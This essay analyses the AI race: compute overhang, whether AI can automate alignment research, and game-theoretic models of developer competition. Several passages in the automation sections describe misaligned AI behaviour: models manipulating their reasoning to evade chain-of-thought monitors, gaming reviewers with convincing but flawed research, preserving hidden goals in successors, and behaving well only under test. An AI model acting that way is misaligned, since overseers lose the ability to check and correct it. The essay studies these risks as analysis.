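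According to a 2025 analysis cited in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Beijing might attack American interests or move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Bauschard writes that a long American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He also asks what the lead would consist of. A country might have the best model while its rival has more factories, robots and drones, and it is not obvious how a few months' advantage in models would lead to military domination. If it wouldn't, democracies could slow down by more than Amodei's limit without the consequences he fears.

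### Would companies spend the lead on safety?

The argument requires a company to give up its lead just when that lead is most valuable commercially. In 2023 Alexander doubted that companies racing through the early years would "turn into model citizens when the stakes get higher". They might use the lead to release lucrative products instead.

Karpf (2026) makes the same point about Anthropic in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He writes that when Amodei called for a slower pace, the company was ahead in the race, preparing to go public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

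Amodei replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has already made such sacrifices, at many points giving up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. He also admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". The lead-saving argument leaves out this effect when it assumes that a developer can hold a lead in reserve without speeding up the field.

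Amodei now thinks alignment research is productive enough to justify using the lead to slow down. So far, companies have accepted delays much shorter than the year or two he has in mind. Lifland notes that Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research, and has delayed one large training run by six weeks while its other research continued. These delays are a real sacrifice in a close race, and no law required Anthropic to accept them. But they amount to only weeks, and the company thinks it needs a year or more.

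Companies that don't slow down may lose some of their lead. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. If a steadier pace prevents such setbacks, the time saved could offset some or all of the time a developer spends on safety.

### Compute overhang

The other argument for speed, which does not require anyone to stay ahead, is that a compute overhang builds up if researchers neglect AI while computers keep improving. The eventual breakthrough then brings a larger jump in capability because it can use all the idle hardware at once.

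OpenAI relied on this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which divided possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff is slow or fast. OpenAI wrote that many of its people thought the safest of the four combinations was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". They expected an earlier AGI to leave less of an overhang and so make a slow takeoff more likely, which would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment. They also thought short timelines were "more amenable to coordination". OpenAI didn't explain why, but fewer companies can build AGI soon than will be able to later, and a few companies can reach an agreement more easily.

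An AI system's ability depends on its effective compute, which is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. To see how the mechanism could work, suppose human-level AI takes 1,000 units of effective compute and superintelligence takes 100,000. The crudest methods have an efficiency of 1 and the best possible methods 100. Hardware starts at 20 units and triples every year. Once human-level AI exists, it quickly finds the best methods.

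| | Researchers improve methods early | Researchers neglect methods |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency when AI reaches human level | 50 | 1 |
| Hardware needed for human-level AI | 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 | 1,000 ÷ 1 = 1,000 |
| Human-level AI arrives | At the start | After 3.6 years |
| Hardware needed for superintelligence, using the best methods | 100,000 ÷ 100 = 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Superintelligence arrives | After 3.6 years | After 3.6 years |
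| Length of takeoff | 3.6 years | Almost none |

If researchers improve AI methods early, human-level AI can only double their efficiency and then has to wait for companies to build 50 times as much hardware before it becomes superintelligent. If those methods are neglected, it can make them a hundred times as efficient on existing computers, and superintelligence follows almost at once.

In his version of the argument, Alexander adds that hardware grows "slowly and conspicuously". A company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs time to raise $1 billion for the next ones. People would probably notice if terrorists or a rogue AI tried to buy that many chips, whereas better methods are much easier to hide.

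In this example, superintelligence arrives on the same date in both columns, but early research means that 3.6 of the years before it are spent with human-level AI instead of weak AI. At the values in the staged model, those years produce about 14 units of alignment work instead of 3.6. This gain depends on hardware growing at the same rate whatever AI developers do, and on researchers being close to the best possible methods when AI reaches human level.

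### What has happened to hardware and methods

Developers sped up the growth of hardware. Alexander wrote in November 2025 that companies such as Google and Microsoft were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. OpenAI was also buying large amounts of hardware in 2026. Early AI products helped attract this money, so building AI quickly, which was meant to use up idle hardware, also led companies to build more hardware.

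If this boom made hardware grow tenfold a year instead of threefold, takeoff in the early-research column would last 1.7 years instead of 3.6 and produce 6.8 units of alignment work. That is still more than the 3.6 units in the other column, but less than half of the original example's total.

Defenders can reply that hardware in constant use is not an overhang. This is true of a computer that is already training the best model its owner can build. But companies also use many of their computers to run existing models for customers, and they could switch those computers to research if a new method made it worthwhile. By Parrack's estimate, a company that quadrupled its research computers this way would roughly double its research speed without buying more chips.

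The assumption that early research uses up the easy improvements in methods is also in doubt, because research can open up new possibilities too. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first models trained to reason at length. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index have since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Researchers found this improvement after years of intense work, when, on that assumption, the easy gains should have been running out.

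Defenders can cite the same figures in reply, because the scores rose steadily after the discovery instead of jumping. People had time to study the first reasoning models before much stronger ones arrived. If researchers had found the method ten years later, with far more hardware, the first reasoning model might have been far more capable. The evidence therefore supports the idea that early discoveries make smaller jumps, but it gives little support to the idea that researchers are approaching a limit.

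AI systems that do research could make the limit even less important. Amodei writes in his September essay that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is helping to build its successors. A summary by Fudan University reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up on a test of optimising code. This result suggests that existing methods are not yet close to the best possible, though one test does not show that a whole training run could become 52 times as efficient.

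Suppose the best possible methods in the example are ten times as efficient as assumed. Human-level AI then needs only five times as much hardware to reach superintelligence, and takeoff lasts 1.5 years. That is long enough for about 5.9 units of alignment work, still more than in the other column. But if hardware also grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts just over eight months and produces 2.8 units. In that case, early research leaves the world worse off than neglect, which would have allowed 3.6 years with weak AI.

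Hardware may slow AI-run research more than this example allows. AI researchers need computers for their experiments, and Parrack's estimate implies that extra computing power brings diminishing returns. If that remains true when AI systems do most of the research, takeoff will be slower than the number of AI researchers suggests.

The overhang argument is more useful now as advice on how to slow down than as a reason to hurry. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* lists overhangs among the drawbacks of restraint, because progress that builds up during a slowdown could later reach a society that has not adapted to it. It still concludes that the world should try hard to be able to restrain AI when safety requires it. How large the overhang gets depends on what the slowdown covers. If companies stop training stronger models but keep buying chips and improving their methods,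 they will be able to make a large jump when the slowdown ends. The jump will be smaller if they also limit the growth of their computing power, as OpenAI suggested in 2023 that the leading developers might one day agree to do.

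## Can AI do the alignment research in the time left?

A developer that gains only a few extra late months could still get a lot of alignment work done in that time if AI did the research. In the staged example, people made 4 units of progress in each late year. If AI systems raised that to 40, a seven-month lead would yield as much progress as people would make in almost six years. OpenAI is counting on this kind of speed-up. Altman and Pachocki wrote in June 2026 that to make enough progress on alignment, "we will need AIs to iterate alongside us".

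### How AI would take over the research

AI would take over alignment research gradually, starting by helping people judge what other AI systems produce. A person who has to approve 5,000 lines of code cannot read them all closely, but a second model can point out 20 lines that seem to cheat on the tests, and the person can check those before deciding. A false alarm wastes only a few minutes, so the second model does not have to be very reliable, though it could still miss a fault or fail to report one it found.

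AI then starts to run experiments that people have designed. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a change in training makes models hide their shortcuts. AI agents write the code, train 50 small models and chart the results. The researcher still chooses the question and interprets the results, but has to trust that the agents ran the experiment properly.

In the last step, AI proposes and tests new alignment methods, and people check its conclusions. The AI now decides which ideas to pursue and which failures are worth reporting. If people approve a method, the developer uses it to train the next model, which takes over the research and helps align the model after that. A flaw that people miss could therefore spread to every later model.

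### From Superalignment to an automated researcher

OpenAI set out a plan to use AI for alignment research in an August 2022 post. It argued that judging this research is much easier than producing it, so its researchers could gradually become reviewers. Its 2023 plan, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, kept the idea, with AI helping people evaluate the outputs of complex models in the short term and think of better alignment techniques later.

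In July 2023 OpenAI formed a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. It would first build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast computing power to scale up that researcher's work. It also planned to train misaligned models on purpose, to test whether its methods would detect the misalignment. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

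The team's best-known experiment tested whether a weak supervisor can get good work out of a stronger model. Researchers trained GPT-4 on the answers of a model about as capable as GPT-2, including its mistakes. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but below its own full ability. So a strong model can partly learn the intended task from a weak supervisor instead of copying its errors. The method did much worse at teaching GPT-4 to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to what alignment requires. GPT-4 also had no reason to mislead its supervisor, whereas a misaligned superintelligence might have one.

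The team lasted ten months, until Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and the company moved the remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the promised 20%. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so even if the company had kept it, the team's share of the total would have shrunk quickly as OpenAI bought more.

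OpenAI's current target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the Superalignment deadline. Altman and Pachocki were a little more cautious in June, writing that by March 2028 the company "may have" AI systems doing a significant fraction of its research alongside people. The goal is also broader now, since the Superalignment team wanted to automate alignment research and OpenAI wants to automate AI research in general. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, points out that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", but it does not commit any fixed share of the automated researchers' time to alignment.

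### How much research AI does now

The September report also announced that OpenAI had met an earlier goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the typical OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with their experiments noticed that fewer people came, and one team stopped holding them.

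The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. People also set research priorities and judged which results were worth pursuing. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher than ever, but it also had far more computing power than in 2025, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

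OpenAI updated its figures in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help and 79% of checks on training runs. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). Agents with this record would be useful as research assistants, but they are not reliable enough to run a laboratory.

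AI has improved fastest at tasks with a clear measure of success. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark of reproducing research results, on which AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later they had reached the top of its scale. Reproducing a result is a good test of the second step, in which AI runs other people's experiments, but it shows much less about whether AI can choose a promising alignment idea.

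METR tried to measure how much all this help had sped up progress at Anthropic. Its staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR compared growth in scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since October 2025 with growth over the previous year and a half. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

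Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the result to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

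The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how closely benchmark scores track real-world ability. But a doubling is plausible even while people run the research, because they have more time for other work when AI takes over the routine tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

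### Why automation also shortens the time

AI that speeds up alignment research will usually speed up capability research too. In the staged example, the late stage lasts two years and produces 8 units of alignment work. If capabilities advance twice as fast, the stage lasts one year, and alignment research has to go twice as fast just to produce the same 8 units.

| Speed of capability research | Speed of alignment research | Length of the late stage | Alignment work done |
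|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 2 years | 8 |
| Doubled | Unchanged | 1 year | 4 |
| Doubled | 1.5 times as fast | 1 year | 6 |
| Doubled | Doubled | 1 year | 8 |
| Doubled | 4 times as fast | 1 year | 16 |

Automation helps alignment only if it speeds up alignment research more than everything else. Even when both double in speed, legislators, courts and the public have half as long to respond, a loss the table leaves out.

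Capability research may well be easier to automate than alignment research. An agent trying to make training more efficient can run an experiment, read the score and try again without asking anyone. An agent trying to make a model more honest can also measure some things, such as how often the model lies on a test, but people may have to decide whether the test measures honesty. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, observes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure.

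The human part of the work then limits the overall speed. Suppose an alignment project takes ten weeks, of which people spend three deciding what to test and what the results mean. If agents do the other seven weeks' work ten times as fast, the project takes 3.7 weeks, which is 2.7 times as fast overall. No agent could make it more than 3.3 times as fast unless people hand over some of their three weeks. OpenAI also says that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. A company in a hurry would be tempted to let AI take over the human part too.

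A developer can offset this by giving alignment a larger share of its agents and computers. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but does not prioritise this, because self-improvement and automated alignment research are more urgent. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their resources between safety and capabilities. METR had planned to check the split at Anthropic, but Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

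OpenAI admits that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Fortune (2026) found that many safety experts share this doubt. They fear that self-improving AI systems could become too capable for people to control before any breakthrough in alignment.

The time may also be shorter than OpenAI's schedule implies. In November, Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI before the Superalignment team existed and now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, though he was speaking for himself. A year from then is before March 2028, so the automated researcher might arrive only shortly before the systems it was meant to help align.

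Christiano expects better grading and fixes for reward hacking to help with the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to keep superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving, so the plan would depend on a discovery made when people have the least time to examine it.

### Pachocki's assessment of alignment

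As OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki is responsible for much of this plan, and his September essay is unusually frank about its weak points. He separates goal alignment, which is whether a model tries to do the task it is given, from value alignment, which is whether it acts on good principles when instructions are unclear or conflict. In the long run he worries mainly about value alignment. A model has to apply its values in situations unlike any in its training, and keep to them whether or not it believes people are watching.

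Developers mainly use two kinds of training to achieve this, and Pachocki thinks both can fail. One rewards a model for following written principles, usually with another AI as the judge. This can work very well in the average case, but it depends on training that covers enough kinds of situations. His example is the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. They refrained from manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them elsewhere.

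The other kind of training draws on the human writing that models first learn from. A developer might add texts that encourage good behaviour, or train the model to act like the well-behaved characters it has read about. But if the developer then trains the model hard to achieve difficult goals, the model can learn to bend its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves them.

Pachocki reports real progress and describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But researchers have no satisfactory theory of how what models learn in training carries over to new situations, and he doubts they can develop one soon "without the help of more powerful AI". Until then, they have to check whether their methods work by observing how models behave. He considers this ability to check arguably even more important than the methods themselves.

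OpenAI checks mainly by reading the model's written reasoning. Like Google, it tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended this monitoring alongside other safety methods in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

Just over a year later, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring models' reasoning was "progressively diminishing". One reason is that models now reason while they talk to people, work with other AI systems and use tools. OpenAI has to supervise much of that communication, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free of supervision. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they have become much more capable even without writing any down, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

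He is hopeful that researchers can slow or reverse the decline, for instance by training monitors that examine a model's internal activity as well as its text. Still, he concludes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He wants developers to direct automated research towards alignment and to coordinate on slowing down when they lack confidence in their safeguards.

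Pachocki has good reason to want AI's help. He notes that past advances in alignment, including reading models' written reasoning, came out of general progress in AI. But by his account, OpenAI needs both a more powerful AI to explain how models generalise and good monitoring to trust that explanation, which is a serious difficulty for the plan. If monitoring weakens as models get stronger, the AI's alignment research will become harder to check as it becomes more useful.

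### Can an untrusted AI do trustworthy research?

Developers want AI to do alignment research because they do not yet know how to make AI trustworthy, so they would have to rely on research by a system they have no good reason to trust. Even without malice, a model that has learned in training to please its graders may produce bad research that looks convincing, with tidy charts and failed experiments left out. A model with goals of its own could do worse by recommending a method that leaves those goals intact in its successor.

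Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his colleague Nate Soares rejected OpenAI's plan in a post that Rob Bensinger wrote for them in late 2022. They described the plan as a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI", but strongly praised OpenAI for publishing one, because a written plan forces a company to state its crucial assumptions where others can criticise them. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too.

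The post gave no reason for expecting the approach to fail. Yudkowsky had given one a few months earlier, in a widely read list of the ways AGI could go wrong. He argued that any AI-generated plan powerful enough to save the world would be too complex for people to check before using it. If so, people could safely use only weaker plans, which would not solve the problem.

OpenAI has argued since 2022 that people can check work they could not have produced. The best support for this comes from mathematics, where software can check a proof step by step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote it.

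Researchers can test some alignment research in a similar way. They can train a model with a hidden fault, such as a habit of sabotaging certain code, and ask an AI to invent a method for finding it. Because they know where the fault is, they can check whether the method works without trusting the AI that invented it. Keeping the faults secret and changing them for every test makes it harder to design a method that only appears to work.

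Checking is much less reliable when people have to use their judgement. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 alignment methods, of which only ten would work. Reviewers accept 95% of the good methods and 5% of the bad ones. They end up with about ten good methods and 50 bad ones, so about one accepted method in six works. If the AI has learned what impresses reviewers and gets 20% of the bad methods past them, fewer than one accepted method in 20 works.

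A second review as accurate as the first would raise the original figure from one in six to almost four in five, if the two reviews made independent mistakes. But reviewers often share the same blind spots, and a capable AI could learn to exploit them. Using other AI systems as reviewers would save time, but systems with similar training might overlook the same faults or have the same goals.

The most important claims in alignment research are also the hardest to check. A mathematical proof contains everything needed to check it, but a claim that a method will keep a superintelligence aligned is a prediction about how a system that does not yet exist will behave in situations nobody has seen. Tests on weaker models give some evidence, but a stronger model may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. A developer also cannot safely test what a system would do with a real chance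 to take control, because a bad result could be irreversible.

The Superalignment team hoped to align only an AI of roughly human ability, which would then help to align its successor. This would be much easier for people than aligning a superintelligence directly, but every later handover from one model to the next would also have to succeed. If each model had a 95% chance of producing an aligned successor, five handovers would all succeed only 77% of the time. People could improve the odds by pausing to check after each handover, but fast self-improvement would leave little time for that.

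The AI Futures Project doubts that the plan will produce an answer soon. Its researcher Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are needed. In December 2026, Lifland wrote that people are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, "even taking into account the nebulous plans" to speed up safety research with AI. A breakthrough could prove this forecast wrong, but the companies have not shown that one is likely within their schedules. According to their own figures, agents mostly run other people's experiments.

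AI might find a promising alignment method within months, but people might still need years to reach the high confidence Lifland demands, because they would have to learn whether the method keeps working as models change. A company that waited for that evidence would lose much of the speed it had gained from automation, which is hard to accept while its rivals are automating their research too.

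## Do safety-minded developers slow the race or feed it?

Competition can make a company less cautious than it wants to be. Suppose two developers would both like to spend another six months testing their next models. If only one does, the other releases first and takes its customers. So both skip the tests, and neither gains a lead.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, called the race between AI developers a collective action problem. Drug companies also profit from being first, but regulators, courts and customers punish unsafe drugs heavily enough to keep safety at an acceptable level. The researchers thought these pressures were weaker in AI.

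Askell and her colleagues modeled a company's choice between being careful and being careless as a comparison of expected payoffs. Let *p* be the chance, in the company's view, that its rival will be careful. The company gets *a* if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone is careless and *d* if both are careless. Being careful is the better choice if *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. A company can therefore become more careful because it trusts its rival more, or because one of the four payoffs changes. They expected caution to be harder when the leaders are close together, since each then gains more by being careless while the other is careful.

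### A model of the race

The best-known model of such a race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each developer has a level of ability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between developers. If *e* is 0, developers don't mind who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

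Suppose two developers have hostility 1, and chance gives each an ability between 0 and 1 that neither knows. Both start with a safety level of 0.9, which makes a win worth 0.9. If one lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01, a gain of 0.009. It would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, a loss of 0.005. Because the gain is larger, it lowers its safety level, and its rival does the same. They stop at 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal.

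The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each developer has a 25% chance of a safe win, down from the 50% each would have had if both had kept full safety. Neither developer has gained an advantage over the other.

The table applies the model's formulas to other cases, with abilities still between 0 and 1.

| Developers | Hostility | Risk if nobody knows any abilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all abilities are known |
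|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Every case becomes safer when developers are less hostile to each other. Having more developers increases the danger in all the cases here, though it can reduce the danger if skill matters much more than cutting corners and each developer knows only its own ability.

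Surprisingly, the risk rises when developers know each other's abilities. Suppose both know that their abilities are 0.9 and 0.5. If hostility is 1, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4, because its score is then 0.5 and the other developer could match it only by taking no precautions. That leaves a 60% chance of disaster. With a larger lead, the leader could choose a higher safety level, but the average gap between two developers is a third, so its average safety level is also a third.

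### When restraint can hold

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about a race between states to build superintelligence. Their example gives a state these payoffs:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The state races | 2 | 1 |

The state does better by matching its rival, whether the rival holds back or races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one results depends on trust. In the 2019 comparison, where *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back pays if 10*p* is greater than 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or whenever *p* is above about 11%. Even imperfect inspections could give each side that much confidence.

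The result depends on the low payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 12 instead of 2, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would defeat any army, and Katzke and Futerman set the payoff low because of what would follow if that were true. Rivals might attack the project before it was finished. The state could lose control of a system stronger than its own forces, or the few people in charge of that system could overthrow the state's democracy.

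They also describe a case in which a cautious state would still build AI. The state sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own AI, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the state does not, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of situation in one model, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A simplified version shows what separates them. It has two equal states, and one that races always beats one that pauses. Winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a catastrophe −*C*. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning later, worth 0.5. Breaking the pause is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*.

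If a catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good (*C* = 1), breaking the pause is worth 0.70, so both states race. If it is five times as bad (*C* = 5), breaking the pause is worth only 0.10, and neither state wants to go first. The states switch from racing to pausing when *C* is about 2.3, or about 1.3 if the loser still gets 30% of the benefits. Even above that level, a state whose rival is already racing gains nothing by pausing, because it would lose without making the race any safer. A race can therefore still start if the states stop trusting each other to pause.

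Roussel and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2013 model partly to the choices each model allows. In their model, states either pause or race, whereas Armstrong's developers can give up a little safety at a time. Roussel and colleagues also let a catastrophe count as much worse than losing to a rival.

Unlike states, companies compete for customers and do not expect rivals to attack their data centres. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and once AI gets ahead of it, a disaster that would end both businesses becomes possible. The firms race if the risk is low, only restraint is stable if it is high, and either outcome is possible in between.

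Firms that cared only about profit would accept a lot of danger. Suppose racing at full speed raises both firms' profits by 20% a year, and safety research advances at half that speed. Slowing down to match it would reduce profit growth by 10 percentage points a year. In the model, slowing down is worthwhile for the firms only if racing carries an effective disaster risk of at least 10% a year.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, which seems to contradict Armstrong's 2013 result. The results differ because Armstrong's developers choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close just gives them a reason to cut safety. Firms that can keep adjusting can respond when a rival speeds up, so openness makes cheating less profitable. Repeated adjustment fits AI development better, since companies train one model after another.

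In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), more competitors make the race faster and riskier. The model covers the same dangerous period as Gan's study of when to pause. Two racing companies get through it in almost 28 months with a 53% chance of catastrophe, three in 18 months with a 75% chance, and four in under 15 months with an 81% chance. If the three companies instead followed a common speed limit chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%.

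Gan set the strength of competition to make three companies race at the assumed speed, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. In the model, each company takes into account only a third of the danger it adds but gets the full advantage of arriving early. If speed no longer helped a company win the market, the risk would fall to 12% even without a common rule.

### How the race gained competitors

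According to Astral Codex Ten, people worried about alignment in the early 2010s wanted above all to avoid a race. They hoped DeepMind, the first big AI company, could go slowly, avoid hype and get everything right. OpenAI's founding in 2015 ended that plan.

OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 message in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In another email from the same lawsuit, listed by Tech Emails, the senders shared the recipient's concern that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create an "AGI dictatorship".

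OpenAI's founders feared what a single leading developer might do, and they soon had a reason to raise as much money as Google in order to act as a counterweight to it. While OpenAI was a nonprofit, Musk gave it under $45 million, and its other donors together gave just over twice that. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) reports that Musk wrote in one email that the project needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

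Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* reports that Amodei had led work on GPT-3, the model from which ChatGPT grew. He writes that he wanted to show that a company could build AI carefully and thereby reduce the risk from the whole industry. Five years later, Dubach described Anthropic in *Two Anthropics* as one of the most aggressive companies at building larger models. Musk, who had also left OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023.

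Each new company gave the world another developer to choose from, but it also added a rival for the others. In the 2013 model, with hostility set to 1 and abilities unknown, the chance of disaster is zero with one developer, 50% with two, 67% with three and 75% with four. But the model assumes that all developers have the same preferences, so it leaves out the possibility that a careful entrant could change how the others behave, which Anthropic's founders were counting on.

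### Would the field have sped up anyway?

The release of ChatGPT is the clearest case of one company's decision changing what others did. Within three months, Microsoft had launched its Bing chatbot and Google had announced Bard. Anthropic had already built a version of Claude but kept it private until March 2023.

Anthropic already had Claude when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the release did not bring the basic invention forward by years. It did show rivals and investors how many people wanted a chatbot, which meant companies had more to lose by waiting. The release therefore sped up products and spending immediately, and probably research later, when companies used the extra money to buy computers.

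The short gaps between companies' advances can support either side. If a rival was already working on the same idea, the leader brought the advance forward by only a few months, but if the rival started because the leader had shown that the idea worked, the leader brought it forward by more. Release dates alone don't show which happened.

The pace of releases in 2026 is weak evidence for the same reason. Anthropic went from the first Mythos to Mythos 5.2 between the spring and November. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra in September and a stronger version, 6.2, by November. Competition is one likely reason for the short intervals, but METR estimates that most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic came from AI's help with research.

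The companies' public statements are better evidence that competition discourages caution. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours. Yet Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will too. Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint.

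If the leaders meant what they said, their situation is closer to Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, because each would rather slow down together than race alone. A company in a true prisoner's dilemma would also call for restraint, since it would gain if others listened. Whether a company accepted a binding limit with inspections would show which dilemma it faced.

In a reply that appears in *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, an early investor in Anthropic argues that AI would have arrived about as fast without his money, because well-known founders have no trouble raising funds. He adds that venture capitalists would probably have backed Anthropic from the start.

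This is a good reason to think that one investor made little difference, but it does not show the same of Anthropic. The investor also concedes that critics have a point under functional decision theory, in which a person chooses roughly as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. If every investor funds a company because another would, together they speed up the field, even if none of them does so individually. The same is true of founders who each join the race because somebody else will.

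### The race to the top

Amodei responds to the charge of racing by arguing that a leading company can also make its rivals more careful. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", the company shows that a responsible practice is possible, then uses market pressure to make others adopt it. He stresses that this does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Amodei's most detailed example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of a practice it is known for, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also use safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and the public can oversee the industry better if companies share detailed analyses of risk.

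Safety frameworks are the main example of a copied practice. Anthropic published the first, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs within months, and that some companies also built biological weapons filters similar to Anthropic's. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly an employee's access, may be another example. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed that month, recommended similar steps. OpenAI's pilot followed in November.

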